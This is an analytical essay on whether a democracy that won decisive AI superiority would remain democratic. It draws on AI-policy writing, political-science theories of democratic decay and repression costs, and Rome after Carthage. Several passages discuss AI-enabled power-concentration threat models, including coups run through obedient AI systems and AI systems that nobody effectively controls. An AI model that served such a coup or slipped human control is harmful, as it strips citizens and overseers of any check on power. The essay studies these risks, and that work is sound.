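# Would a Democracy That Wins Decisive AI Superiority Stay Democratic?

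## What the question is and who raises it

States now compete over artificial intelligence, above all the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable models. A common view in American AI companies and in Washington is that the world will be safer if democracies rather than autocracies hold the lead, and safer still if the lead is large. People who take this view have written at length about what an autocracy might do with such a lead, but much less about whether a democracy that won it would stay democratic.

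### The case for a democratic lead

*2028*, published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, starts from the position that democracies "must lead" in developing and deploying AI. It argues that the countries that build the most advanced systems will shape the rules for everyone else. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. New military capabilities could reach the field in weeks. A close race would also push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, while a comfortable lead would leave time for caution.

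Anthropic proposes tightening controls on exports of advanced chips to China and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. It thinks the two measures together might secure the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the scenario it fears, Chinese models trail by only a few months and Beijing makes up the difference by putting AI to use faster.

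Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already proposed a more ambitious plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly and keep key resources such as chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy, until its adversaries found it better to stop competing. If everything went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the United States without a comparable rival.

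Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever leads in powerful AI will be able to set terms for everybody else.
2. An autocrat with that power would use it for repression at home and abroad.
3. An elected government would use it with more restraint, because voters, courts, legislatures and journalists can make abuse costly.
4. Those restraints will still work after the elected government has won.

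Anthropic does not argue for the fourth step. It does list "resilience", a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic transition, as one of four fronts of the competition, but then sets the subject aside. (The paper looks only two years ahead, which may be part of the reason.)

Amodei comes closer. He concedes that a successful entente would still leave open the fight between democracy and autocracy inside each country, and he sees "no strong reason" to think that AI structurally favours democracy, since it seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. His hope is that the balance would tip once democracies controlled the best systems. They could get uncensored information to people living under dictators, and people with better health and education are less inclined to support authoritarian leaders. Most of this is about how autocracies might open up. Applied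 to the country that controls the AI, the reasoning is close to circular, because it begins by supposing that the country behaves as a democracy. (By January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, was listing democracies themselves among the possible abusers.)

Critics of the entente have mostly raised other objections. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical preferences. An opinion piece in the magazine Current Affairs objects to sorting countries into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points to how America's current leaders behave. This objection is closer to the fourth step, but the difficulty does not depend on who holds office now. A well-run democracy would face the same difficulty once nobody outside it could resist its power.

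### What would make a lead decisive

Decisive AI superiority means a lead in AI large enough that no other state or coalition of states could resist the leader militarily or economically. A lead of a year or two is not necessarily enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older term, "decisive strategic advantage", is similar. It means an advantage "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A leader can meet either definition without wanting domination, as long as nobody could prevent it.

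The military route is easier to picture than the economic one. Amodei writes that if one country's armed forces controlled the equivalent of a nation of geniuses and other countries had nothing similar, the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, examines the economic route. Davidson warns that the ideas are speculative and that he holds the conclusions lightly.

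Economies today grow roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change: an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size of Britain's. Davidson's argument needs growth to become faster than exponential. Once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output directly into more labour, which produces more output, which pays for more labour again. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson's charts use the equation

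$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is output at the start, $t$ is time and $k$ is a constant for the strength of the feedback. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment is $kY$, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose a leading country starts with 60 units of output and everyone else, trading freely as a single bloc, starts with 40. If $k$ is 0.001 per year, the leader initially grows at 6% a year and the others at 4%.

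| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

For ten years the shares move only modestly. Then the leader runs away. The others are about three times richer than when they started, nobody has attacked them, and they have become economically irrelevant. (Shortly afterwards the formula sends the leader's output to infinity, which no real economy can do, so the last rows show a direction and are no forecast.)

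The result depends on who starts with more than half. If the leader starts with 25 units and the others with 75, the others outgrow the leader instead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so, as Davidson notes, it could not currently outgrow the rest of the world alone. He thinks a lead in AI might change that. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The eightfold rise presumably applies to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, since eight times 25% would be 200%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

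Having more than half is still not enough. No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade could be very expensive for a while. Davidson thinks the leader could recover, because an economy that doubles every year or faster soon makes up the loss. He worries more about copying, because followers can imitate what a leader has to invent, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, perhaps by directing workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to keep blocking profitable sales by its own companies and keep out spies and hackers. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading.

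Some people think copying would be easier to stop. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, argues that once AIs do the research, no human will know the important secrets and no human spy will be able to steal them. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a big enough head start ("years definitely, months maybe") could then outgrow everyone else, if the others didn't attack it or impose a severe embargo.

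Davidson suggests two ways the effort to block copying might come about. The United States and its allies might extend today's chip controls until authoritarian countries fell hopelessly behind. Or a small group might stage a coup in the United States, use obedient AIs to run the government and much of the economy, and ban trade that helped others catch up. A coup would end democracy before superiority arrived. Even the alliance route requires a government with unusual control over what its companies may sell and to whom, so it could strain democratic limits well before anyone had won.

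Davidson also points out that the winners could later split in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. He answers that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold the winners together, or that a government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. Neither answer helps if the faction excluding the others has captured the government.

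### How large the lead is now

No country is close to superiority of this kind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Recent estimates are close to that average. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, despite a roughly 16-to-one American advantage in AI computing power, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a nine-month gap.

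Other measures make the gap look small. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a 2.7% difference between the two countries' best models. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) described a trial in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for a fictional coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. The Chinese model Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99.

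These findings are compatible with a lag of six or seven months. A percentage compares two scores on the same day, while the estimates in months measure how long ago American models performed as well as Chinese ones do now. A task that most models complete is also a poor way to tell them apart. The difference in price still matters a good deal for which country's AI the world uses.

The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast technology is advancing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal about five years of ordinary progress, which is a serious advantage but not obviously one the other side couldn't overcome. ChinaTalk estimates that if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones, the gap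 would be 13 to 14 months, just inside the range that Anthropic wants. It is unclear whether that would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. None had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better.

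### How a democracy can stop being one

Political scientists distinguish several ways in which democracies decay, and the differences affect what to look for in a country with a decisive AI lead. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) uses "backsliding" for any state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain a democracy. In Senegal between 2006 and 2008, President Abdoulaye Wade curtailed the right to protest, tampered with the electoral calendar and created an upper house dominated by his own appointees, but voters were still able to remove him in 2012. Democratic breakdown occurs when a country no longer counts as a democracy, as in Thailand in May 2014, when the army seized power without promising elections.

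Bermeo uses the term "executive aggrandizement" for gradual backsliding in which an elected leader removes the checks on executive power one by one, through legal channels. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a referendum in 2010 that, among many other changes, let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law gave his justice minister more control over the body that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts. Because voters or elected officials approve each change, the leader can present it as the will of the people, and opponents have trouble saying which step to resist.

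In a self-coup, which is much faster, a leader already in office tries to seize or keep power unlawfully, for example by closing the legislature or overturning an election. Alberto Fujimori carried one out in Peru in 1992, when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution. Bermeo counts five self-coups worldwide in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. On that record, a democracy with decisive AI superiority would be more likely to lose its checks one at a time than overnight, unless AI made self-coups easier again.

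No country has ever held such superiority, so the evidence has to come from countries that have experienced something like part of it. Three changes in a government's position seem most likely to matter. First, with no foreign state left to fear, leaders may have less need of their citizens' loyalty, and citizens may have less reason to stay united. Second, a government whose machines do the watching and the fighting no longer has to persuade soldiers, police officers and clerks to obey. Third, a state that lives on income from AI, as some states live on oil, has less need to tax its people's work, and so less need to bargain with them.

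## How AI superiority could loosen the limits on a democratic government

Even a ruler who doesn't want to share power has to raise money, defend the borders and get orders carried out. For most of history this has required many people, who could ask for something in return.

The argument that decisive AI superiority could end this bargain, even in a democracy, has five steps:

1. Governments accept limits on their power partly because they need citizens as soldiers, workers, taxpayers and officials.
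2. AI can take over much of that work, so the need shrinks.
3. A country with decisive superiority has no external rival that could exploit its citizens' disloyalty or idleness.
4. Refusing what citizens want, or withdrawing rights they already have, therefore becomes cheaper than giving way.
5. Nothing else, such as a court, a newspaper, a powerful company or a habit of obeying the constitution, is strong enough to make up the difference.

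Automation alone might loosen the limits on a democratic government, so the argument could hold without the step about rivals. But without that step, the argument would apply equally to any country with good AI, not specifically to one with a decisive lead.

### What governments need people for

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways in which people keep large institutions working in their interest. People do this deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also do it without trying, because governments and economies can't work without human labour and thought, and so have to treat people at least well enough to get it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter even more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

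A government funded mainly by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its workers and keep them productive. It would have less reason to do so if most of its money came from taxing AI profits. States that depend on oil revenue are the usual comparison. A government also needs police and soldiers, who might overthrow it, or stand aside while somebody else does, if it treats the population they come from too badly. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and might let a government stop protests before they grew. Officials and judges also use discretion when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could take over some of this work and make legislation so complicated that ordinary people could no longer deal with it directly.

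Tom Davidson, who examined how one country might outgrow the rest of the world, makes a similar point about officials in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. If a president ordered mass surveillance of doubtful legality, Davidson says, officials would probably delay it and question whether it was lawful. Leaders depend on hundreds or thousands of such people, but developers could build AI systems for "complete obedience" to replace them. Davidson thinks governments that replace officials with AI must not choose systems that obey every instruction, so he believes a government could avoid losing this resistance.

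Kulveit and colleagues ultimately worry that people in general, rulers included, will lose influence to AI systems that nobody effectively controls. But a victorious democracy could stop being democratic even if its rulers kept full control of their AI systems, as long as everyone else lost the means to control the rulers. In either case, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, a heavily automated state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, so citizens could lose influence during years when the government seemed to be working unusually well.

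*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled halfway, people would keep the jobs that AI still couldn't do, along with some bargaining power. The criticism is weaker here because a country is unlikely to win decisive superiority unless progress continues.

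### Which supports of democracy automation would weaken

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) examines why democracies arose and lasted, and whether those reasons would still hold after large-scale automation. He reviewed research in political science, economics, international relations and security studies, grouped the competing theories, and assessed the evidence for each group. He then collected forecasts of how automation would affect each factor. He concentrated on transitions to democracy that rulers led or helped along, arguing that these have been more common than revolutions and less likely to reverse. He ran no statistical tests of his own, and he warns that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data.

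| | Explanation | What automation might change |
|---|---|---|
| Why democracies arose | Growth made societies more equal, so elites had less to fear from voters who wanted redistribution | Growth continues, but ownership may become more concentrated |
| | Rulers offered political rights to people they asked to fight in wars and pay for them | Armies need fewer recruits, though citizens might still pay taxes for wars |
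| | Industry needed educated workers, who gained bargaining power | Employers need fewer skilled people |
| Why democracies lasted | They grew faster and may have innovated more | AI does much of the innovating under any kind of government |
| | They won more of their wars, with motivated soldiers and better technology | Soldiers' motivation matters less |
| | They processed information and corrected mistakes better | AI helps a central authority do the same |

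The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars, which fits the idea of a bargain with soldiers. Von Knebel himself points out a gap in the education explanation. Schooling took decades to produce benefits, and these were spread widely, so an individual factory owner had little reason to give anything up for it. He also cites a study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies less innovative, and two others that found no link between autocracy and innovation.

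He gives two answers about which of democracy's supports is most at risk. In his review of each factor, he calls the advantage in processing information "arguably the most likely to vanish", since AI might handle the volumes of data that defeated Soviet planners. In his abstract, he says the main threat comes from automated labour and rising inequality. Both can be true, because the support most likely to disappear may not be the most important one.

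Democracy's information advantage probably matters least for a country that has already won. On this account, democracies lasted because they outperformed autocracies, but a winner with no rivals could grow more slowly, fight worse and plan badly without being overtaken. Voters might still object to getting poorer, if they still had an effective way to object. The remaining limit would be the elites' need for soldiers and workers at home, which AI directly reduces.

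Von Knebel describes two routes to autocracy. On the economic route, elites have more to lose from redistribution as inequality rises, and less to gain from a population whose work they no longer need, so they resist redistribution harder, which increases inequality further. On the military route, rulers need fewer soldiers and can put down revolts more easily. He thinks an autocracy that kept providing its people with basic services might be especially stable.

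### What changes when the rival is gone

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025), identifies foreign competition as another limit on governments. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she pointed out that other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union fell after decades of visible competition with countries run differently. A single dominant power could be badly governed for a very long time without a neighbour invading it or showing its citizens a better way to run a country.

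But rivalry also pushes governments towards the automation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. They list geopolitical competition among the main reasons for states to adopt AI, since a country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind one that doesn't. Hadshar's fictional scenario follows the same pattern. An American company makes a breakthrough in 2029, and the government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a classified council of officials and company executives. When the president later tries to block a merger that would give one company control of 60% of American AI computing power, the council's economic models predict that China would then overtake the United States, and the proposal is abandoned.

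Victory would remove that excuse. A government with nothing to fear could publish more, slow down and restore human approval of important decisions. But it would probably have already built the automated forces in order to win, and winning would not oblige it to dismantle them. Much therefore depends on whether emergency powers tend to lapse when the emergency ends, a question the historical cases can help answer.

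### When repression costs more than giving way

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a theory of how rulers decide whether to share power. They start with a society in which a rich elite rules and ordinary people have no vote but can occasionally threaten strikes, riots or revolution. The elite can repress them, promise them better policies or give them the vote. People have little reason to believe a promise, because the elite can break it once the threat passes. The vote is harder to take back, so the elite may have to grant it when nothing less would be believable.

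The choice depends on what repression would cost. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *Democratization or Repression?*, compare three kinds of elite. A tough one can repress at no cost and concedes nothing. A flexible one could repress successfully, but makes a limited concession because that is cheaper. A weak one cannot repress at all and has to grant full democracy. (This assumes that people know which kind they face. If they don't, a limited concession can look like weakness and invite a revolt, which may leave rulers choosing between repression and full democracy.)

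In simplified form, rulers concede when

$$R > C$$

where $R$ is what repression would cost them and $C$ is what they would lose by conceding. AI could make a weak or flexible ruler tough by lowering $R$. Suppose that repression has two costs, the price of enforcement and the revenue lost to unrest:

$$R = E + sT$$

Here $E$ is spending on enforcers and their machines, $T$ is government revenue and $s$ is the share of revenue that strikes and disorder would destroy.

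In an illustrative example, a government takes in $1,000 billion a year, and giving its citizens what they want would cost its leaders the equivalent of $120 billion. Repression would require a million enforcers at $100,000 each, a total of $100 billion, and the resulting unrest would destroy 20% of revenue. With AI, the government would need only 100,000 enforcers, plus $30 billion of machines. If AI also produced most of the taxable income, unrest would destroy only 3% of revenue.

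| Situation | Enforcement ($bn) | Revenue lost ($bn) | Cost of repression ($bn) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 200 | 300 | Concede |
| AI replaces most enforcers | 40 | 200 | 240 | Concede |
| AI produces most taxable income | 100 | 30 | 130 | Concede |
| AI does both | 40 | 30 | 70 | Repress |

With these figures, neither robot police nor AI income is enough alone to make repression worthwhile. Robot police are of limited use to a government that a general strike can bankrupt. A government with plenty of AI income still has to pay a million people to hold down the rest, although repression comes close to being worthwhile in that case. The calculation leaves out the chance that the enforcers refuse orders, which probably matters more than their wages.

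The theory needs some adjustment before it fits a country that is already democratic. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson apply it in reverse, arguing that a rich elite has a reason to overthrow democracy because democracy redistributes, and more so where inequality is greater. For an elected leader, $C$ might include the risk of losing office or of going to prison afterwards, which is hard to express in dollars. The leader also needn't withdraw every right at once. Modern democracies usually decay in small steps, so the leader would face the comparison again at each step, which would have its own, smaller $R$.

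How much rulers fear revolt is open to dispute. Von Knebel doubts that this fear was the driving force behind modern democracy, partly because countries whose citizens own many guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and it still took NATO air power to help bring Muammar al-Qaddafi down. This evidence is limited, since Acemoglu and Robinson also count strikes and demonstrations as threats, and those don't require guns. Strikes would still depend on the strikers' labor being needed.

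Another of their results is that if people would lose more from a revolution than they could gain, the elite stays in power without conceding anything or repressing anyone. Hadshar mentions a similar point as a possible comfort: leaders who were certain to keep power would have no rational reason to censor or torture (though some might do it from spite or fanaticism). A country could then be fairly free from day to day, but its people would have no way to defend that freedom if the leaders changed their minds.

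### Would abundance make sharing easier?

If AI made a country enormously rich, its leaders could keep everyone comfortable at little cost to themselves. Hadshar lists this among the reasons even very concentrated power might turn out tolerably. In the illustrative example, suppose revenue rises tenfold, to $10,000 billion, while meeting citizens' demands still costs $120 billion. Unrest that destroyed 3% of revenue would now cost $300 billion, so even a government with automated police would again save money by meeting the demands.

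The result reverses if demands grow along with the economy. At the original 12% of revenue they would cost $1,200 billion, against $340 billion for repression. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the stakes do grow in this way. In their model the elite prefers repression to democracy when the share of income that repression destroys, $\kappa$, is below

$$\tilde{\kappa} = \tau - \frac{\delta}{\theta}(\tau - C_\tau)$$

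This rearranges their formula. Here $\tau$ is the tax rate that a majority would choose, $\delta$ is the elite's share of the population, $\theta$ is its share of income, and $C_\tau$ is the waste caused by taxation, as a share of average income. The term after the minus sign is what the elite gets back when the government shares out the revenue equally. If the elite is a tenth of the population and earns half the income, the tax rate is 30% and the waste is 5%, then the threshold is 25%, so the elite would accept repression that cost it up to a quarter of its income.

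Average income doesn't appear in the formula, so making everyone ten times richer leaves the threshold unchanged. Concentrating income in fewer hands raises it and makes repression more attractive. This is probably too pessimistic about very rich societies, where an extra billion dollars may matter little to someone who already has trillions. But abundance seems more likely to protect people's living standards than their political rights. Leaders can pay for living standards out of growth, but people's right to remove them threatens their jobs however rich the country is.

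### How power could concentrate without a coup

Qureshi objected that people in countries such as the United States campaigned for decades to win the vote, and would surely be outraged if anyone tried to take it away. Hadshar agrees that the vote would probably stay, but she imagines elections in which small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies supplying them. Few people have jobs, so the campaigns are about state handouts, and the candidate who offers the nicest ones wins. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people read and believe.

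*Extreme power concentration* describes three processes that could reinforce one another. People might use AI to seize control of institutions, some might become rich enough to bypass them, and most of the public might lose the ability to understand what was happening in time to organise against it. Elections every few years could also become too slow to have much influence if technology were changing society within months.

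Each part of this scenario is plausible, but many things would have to go wrong together. If several AI companies competed for customers, bias in one company's products would help its rivals attract them. Wealthy people outside the leading companies, opposition politicians and most officials would stand to lose, and they now have power they could use to resist. Hadshar accepts that regulation might prove adequate and that one developer might never gain a self-reinforcing lead.

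Much therefore depends on how widely people inside the country can use the best AI. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, writing in the Nepali Times, thinks the worst outcomes are avoidable only if decentralised, open-source models prevail, and that closed models have the momentum for now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties, within and across countries. Davidson told Gultasli that companies might prefer to keep their strongest systems for their own research, or have to restrict them because they were too good at hacking. Perhaps only a few hundred or a few thousand people would then control them.

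A decisive lead makes it harder to give citizens wide access to AI, because the controls that stop foreigners from copying the technology also limit what citizens can get. Publishing the technology openly would do the most to spread it at home, but it would also give up the lead.

### Courts, legislatures and habit

Other branches of government would have AI too, not just the executive. Davidson imagines legislatures using it to find out what people want, explain policies to them and negotiate at machine speed while human leaders keep the final decision. Legislatures may need that speed because events may speed up. If events moved ten times faster, as much would happen during a one-day decision as now happens in ten days. Hadshar proposes giving Congress and auditors access to the most capable systems even when these are too dangerous for general release. Journalists could use good AI to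 read documents that would have taken a newsroom years to get through.

All of this would help legislatures, courts and the press learn more and act on it faster, but it wouldn't give them anyone to enforce their decisions. A court that used AI to write better judgments faster would still depend on officials, police and ultimately voters to take its side if the executive ignored them. These institutions' access to AI would also depend on whoever supplies it. Hadshar worries about how the Supreme Court and journalists will get their information in 10 or 20 years. She also notes that giving the government more oversight of AI companies to prevent corporate abuses would make government abuses easier.

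Constitutions and norms may hold even where nobody has much bargaining power. Britain gave the vote to millions of men and women in 1918 and did not take it back after the army demobilized. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory allows for this. They distinguish the power people have because they can use force or cause disruption from the power that political institutions give them. Their example of the second kind is Britain's Labour Party in the early 2000s, which governed because it had won an election. Because institutions tend to last, citizens in their account want the vote rather than a promise.

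It is hard to say how long a constitution can outlast the conditions that produced it, but this depends partly on who carries out its rules. Norms work through clerks, judges and soldiers who may refuse orders they think are wrong, and a government that replaces these people with AI systems has to decide whether the systems will refuse such orders too. Automation could even make a constitution harder to break if AI systems were made to refuse illegal orders, but someone other than the leader would have to control how developers trained the systems and be able to check that training.

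### What the argument predicts

No past case combines all the conditions, but each premise has consequences that history or current events can support or contradict.

- **Governments share power because they need people.** Rights should expand when a state needs more soldiers, workers or taxpayers, and come under pressure when it needs fewer. A country that kept widening the franchise while it was militarily secure would count against this.
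- **Income that doesn't come from citizens weakens their control.** Democracies that discover a large source of rent should become less accountable. If those with strong institutions beforehand stay democratic, then institutions can hold without the tax bargain.
- **People who can refuse orders are a real restraint.** Self-coups should tend to fail when soldiers and officials refuse to cooperate, and those refusals should make a difference that courts and elections didn't make alone.
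- **An external rival keeps a democracy in order.** Domestic conflict and abuse of power should increase after a major rival disappears. If executives instead gain power during wars and lose it in peacetime, rivalry is part of the danger.
- **Governments use repression more when it gets cheaper.** Surveillance should spread as its cost falls, and should outlast the threat that justified it. Legislatures and courts that regularly cut it back would be evidence for the other side.
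- **Power can concentrate while elections continue.** Measures of judicial independence, press freedom and limits on the executive should fall well before elections stop being competitive.
- **Norms and constitutions are too weak without bargaining power behind them.** Old, rich democracies should break down about as readily as others once their leaders need citizens less. If they almost never do, even under severe strain, the argument loses much of its force.

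## Rome after the destruction of Carthage

By the middle of the second century BC, the Roman Republic had beaten every state that could threaten it. A little over a century later, it had become a monarchy. Roman writers connected the two because they thought *metus hostilis* ("fear of the enemy") had held the Republic together, and that Romans turned on one another once it was gone. If they were right, Rome is the oldest evidence that a self-governing state needs an external rival.

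### From Carthage to Augustus

Carthage, a trading city in what is now Tunisia, fought two long wars against Rome in the third century BC. In the second, Hannibal invaded Italy and came close to winning. Carthage surrendered in 201, gave up its overseas possessions and nearly all its fleet, and agreed not to go to war without Roman permission. By the 150s it was rich again, and the senator Cato the Elder demanded its destruction whatever the Senate was debating. Scipio Nasica, who had twice been consul (one of the two annual heads of government), opposed him. *Notes on Livy's Conception of History* (Kajanto, 1958) traces a version of Nasica's argument in which fear of Carthage kept the Romans united and easy to govern.

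Cato got his way. Roman armies besieged Carthage in 149, destroyed it in 146 and sold the survivors into slavery.

Thirteen years later Tiberius Gracchus proposed giving poor citizens public land that richer citizens had occupied. He was a tribune, one of the officials whom ordinary citizens elected to protect them. When another tribune vetoed the bill, Gracchus had the assembly vote him out of office, which was unprecedented, and then stood for a second term. A crowd of senators and their followers, led by Nasica's son, beat Gracchus to death along with some 300 of his supporters.

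In 88 BC the consul Sulla was about to take an army east against Mithridates, king of Pontus, when a tribune had the assembly transfer the command to Sulla's rival, Marius. Sulla appealed to his soldiers, who were looking forward to the plunder, and marched on Rome with six legions. No Roman commander had marched on the city before. He later won a second civil war, made himself dictator, published lists of citizens whom anyone was free to kill, and retired. Julius Caesar began another civil war in 49 BC and was dictator for life when a group of senators murdered him in 44 BC. From 27 BC his heir Augustus ruled as a monarch in all but name, although the Senate still met and the assemblies still elected consuls.

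### What fear was supposed to do

The fullest version of the theory comes from Sallust, a politician who served under Caesar and took up history after his career ended badly. His first book, *Catiline's War*, places the turning point at the destruction of Carthage, when "all seas and lands were open". In his account, leisure and wealth corrupted people who had coped well with hardship. They wanted power, then money, and became dishonest in getting them.

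In *The War with Jugurtha*, Sallust gives fear a larger role. Before 146 BC, he writes, the Senate and people governed together in moderation because "fear of the enemy preserved the good morals of the state". Afterwards the nobles abused their position and the people abused their liberty. The nobles had the advantage because they were well organised, while the commons were numerous and scattered. A few men therefore controlled the treasury, the provinces and the public offices. Generals shared the spoils of war with their friends, and powerful neighbours drove soldiers' parents and children off the land while the soldiers were away.

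The argument, without its moralising, is that a politician accepts some defeats when a foreign enemy might destroy the state, because he would lose more by weakening the state than he would gain by beating a domestic opponent. When no enemy can destroy it, he has less reason to accept defeat, and whoever is best organised takes the most.

Polybius, a Greek historian writing about a century before Sallust, also expected success to ruin Rome. He described its constitution as a mixture of monarchy (the consuls), aristocracy (the Senate) and democracy (the people), in which each part could obstruct the others. A consul on campaign needed the Senate to send grain, clothing and pay, and a single tribune could stop the Senate from meeting. In an emergency the parts worked together. In peacetime, when prosperity made people arrogant, he thought the constitution would correct itself, since the other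 two parts would block any part that grew too strong.

Polybius did not expect Rome's constitution to last for ever. He argued that once a state has uncontested power, its citizens live more extravagantly and compete more fiercely for office. Candidates flatter the people, who end up demanding the largest share of everything, and mob rule follows under the name of democracy. In his general account of constitutional change, mob rule lasts until the crowd finds a master. He probably wrote this before most of Rome's political violence, and his forecast was fairly accurate, though generals with armies did more of the damage than crowds.

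Sallust does not share Polybius's faith in constitutional checks. *'Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean'* (Paleo-Paz, 2023) reads him as holding that only an outside threat could keep the Senate and the people united, and that chance determined whether Rome faced one. A democracy that had beaten all its rivals would no longer have such a threat to restrain it and would have to rely on the constitutional checks that Polybius described.

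### Whether Romans united when they were afraid

Sallust dated the start of Rome's decline earlier in each successive work. Paleo-Paz points out that in *Catiline's War*, written around 42 BC, the real decline begins only when Sulla returns from the East, some 60 years after Carthage fell. In *The War with Jugurtha*, it begins as soon as Rome no longer has Carthage to fear. In the *Histories*, Sallust's last work, which survives only in fragments, powerful men have behaved outrageously since the beginning because of human nature. Kapust (2011), in *Channeling Conflict through Antagonistic Rhetoric in the War with Catiline*, finds the same shift in how Sallust treats class conflict. The conference paper *Cycles of History* argues that Sallust had been this pessimistic all along, and idealised the early Romans in his first book to make the conspirator Catiline look worse.

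The later version is easier to defend because it requires only that harmony came and went with danger, not that Rome was harmonious before 146. According to the *Histories*, the nobles governed fairly while they feared the exiled king Tarquin and the Etruscans, then treated the plebs (the common people) like slaves, and the two groups stopped quarrelling during the war with Hannibal.

But the plebs in this account rebelled while they were paying for and fighting in continual wars. They took up arms, left the city for a nearby hill, and won the right to have tribunes. Because of the wars, they had taxes and military service to withhold. This fits better with the theory that rulers share power when they need soldiers and taxpayers than with the theory that fear makes everyone behave.

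| Period (BC) | Danger from abroad | Politics in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| 490s | Frequent wars with neighbours | Plebs leave the city and win tribunes |
| 218–201 | Hannibal invades Italy | Class conflict largely stops |
| 201–149 | Carthage weakened but still standing | Little violence, though tribunes jail both consuls in a dispute over conscription in 151 |
| 146–133 | No comparable rival | More disputes over conscription, then the killing of Tiberius Gracchus |
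| 113–101 | Cimbri and their allies destroy Roman armies | Riots and prosecutions, but no civil war |
| 88 | Mithridates overruns Roman territory in Asia | Sulla marches on Rome |

Sallust's theory has trouble explaining the period from 201 to 149, which he thought the best in Roman history. Augustine, the Christian bishop who discussed the theory some 450 years later, took him to mean that fear of losing the peace with Carthage, rather than love of good order, had kept the Romans in harmony. Augustine also objected in *The City of God* that Rome treated Scipio Africanus, the general who had beaten Hannibal, with gross ingratitude during these years. Carthage was by then in no condition to conquer Italy, so either the Romans went on fearing a city that could no longer hurt them much, or something else kept them fairly peaceful.

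Fear returned on a smaller scale during the war against Jugurtha, king of Numidia in North Africa. Sallust describes grief and alarm in the city after Jugurtha's forces humiliated a Roman army, and anger at its commander, Aulus. The people set up a court to investigate nobles they suspected of taking Jugurtha's money. *The War with Jugurtha* describes the Senate, the allies and the whole state enthusiastically supporting Metellus when he took over the war. In this war, danger seems to have made leaders more answerable as well as uniting people. But Sallust also thought that people first resisted the arrogance of the nobles during this war, beginning a struggle that ended in civil war.

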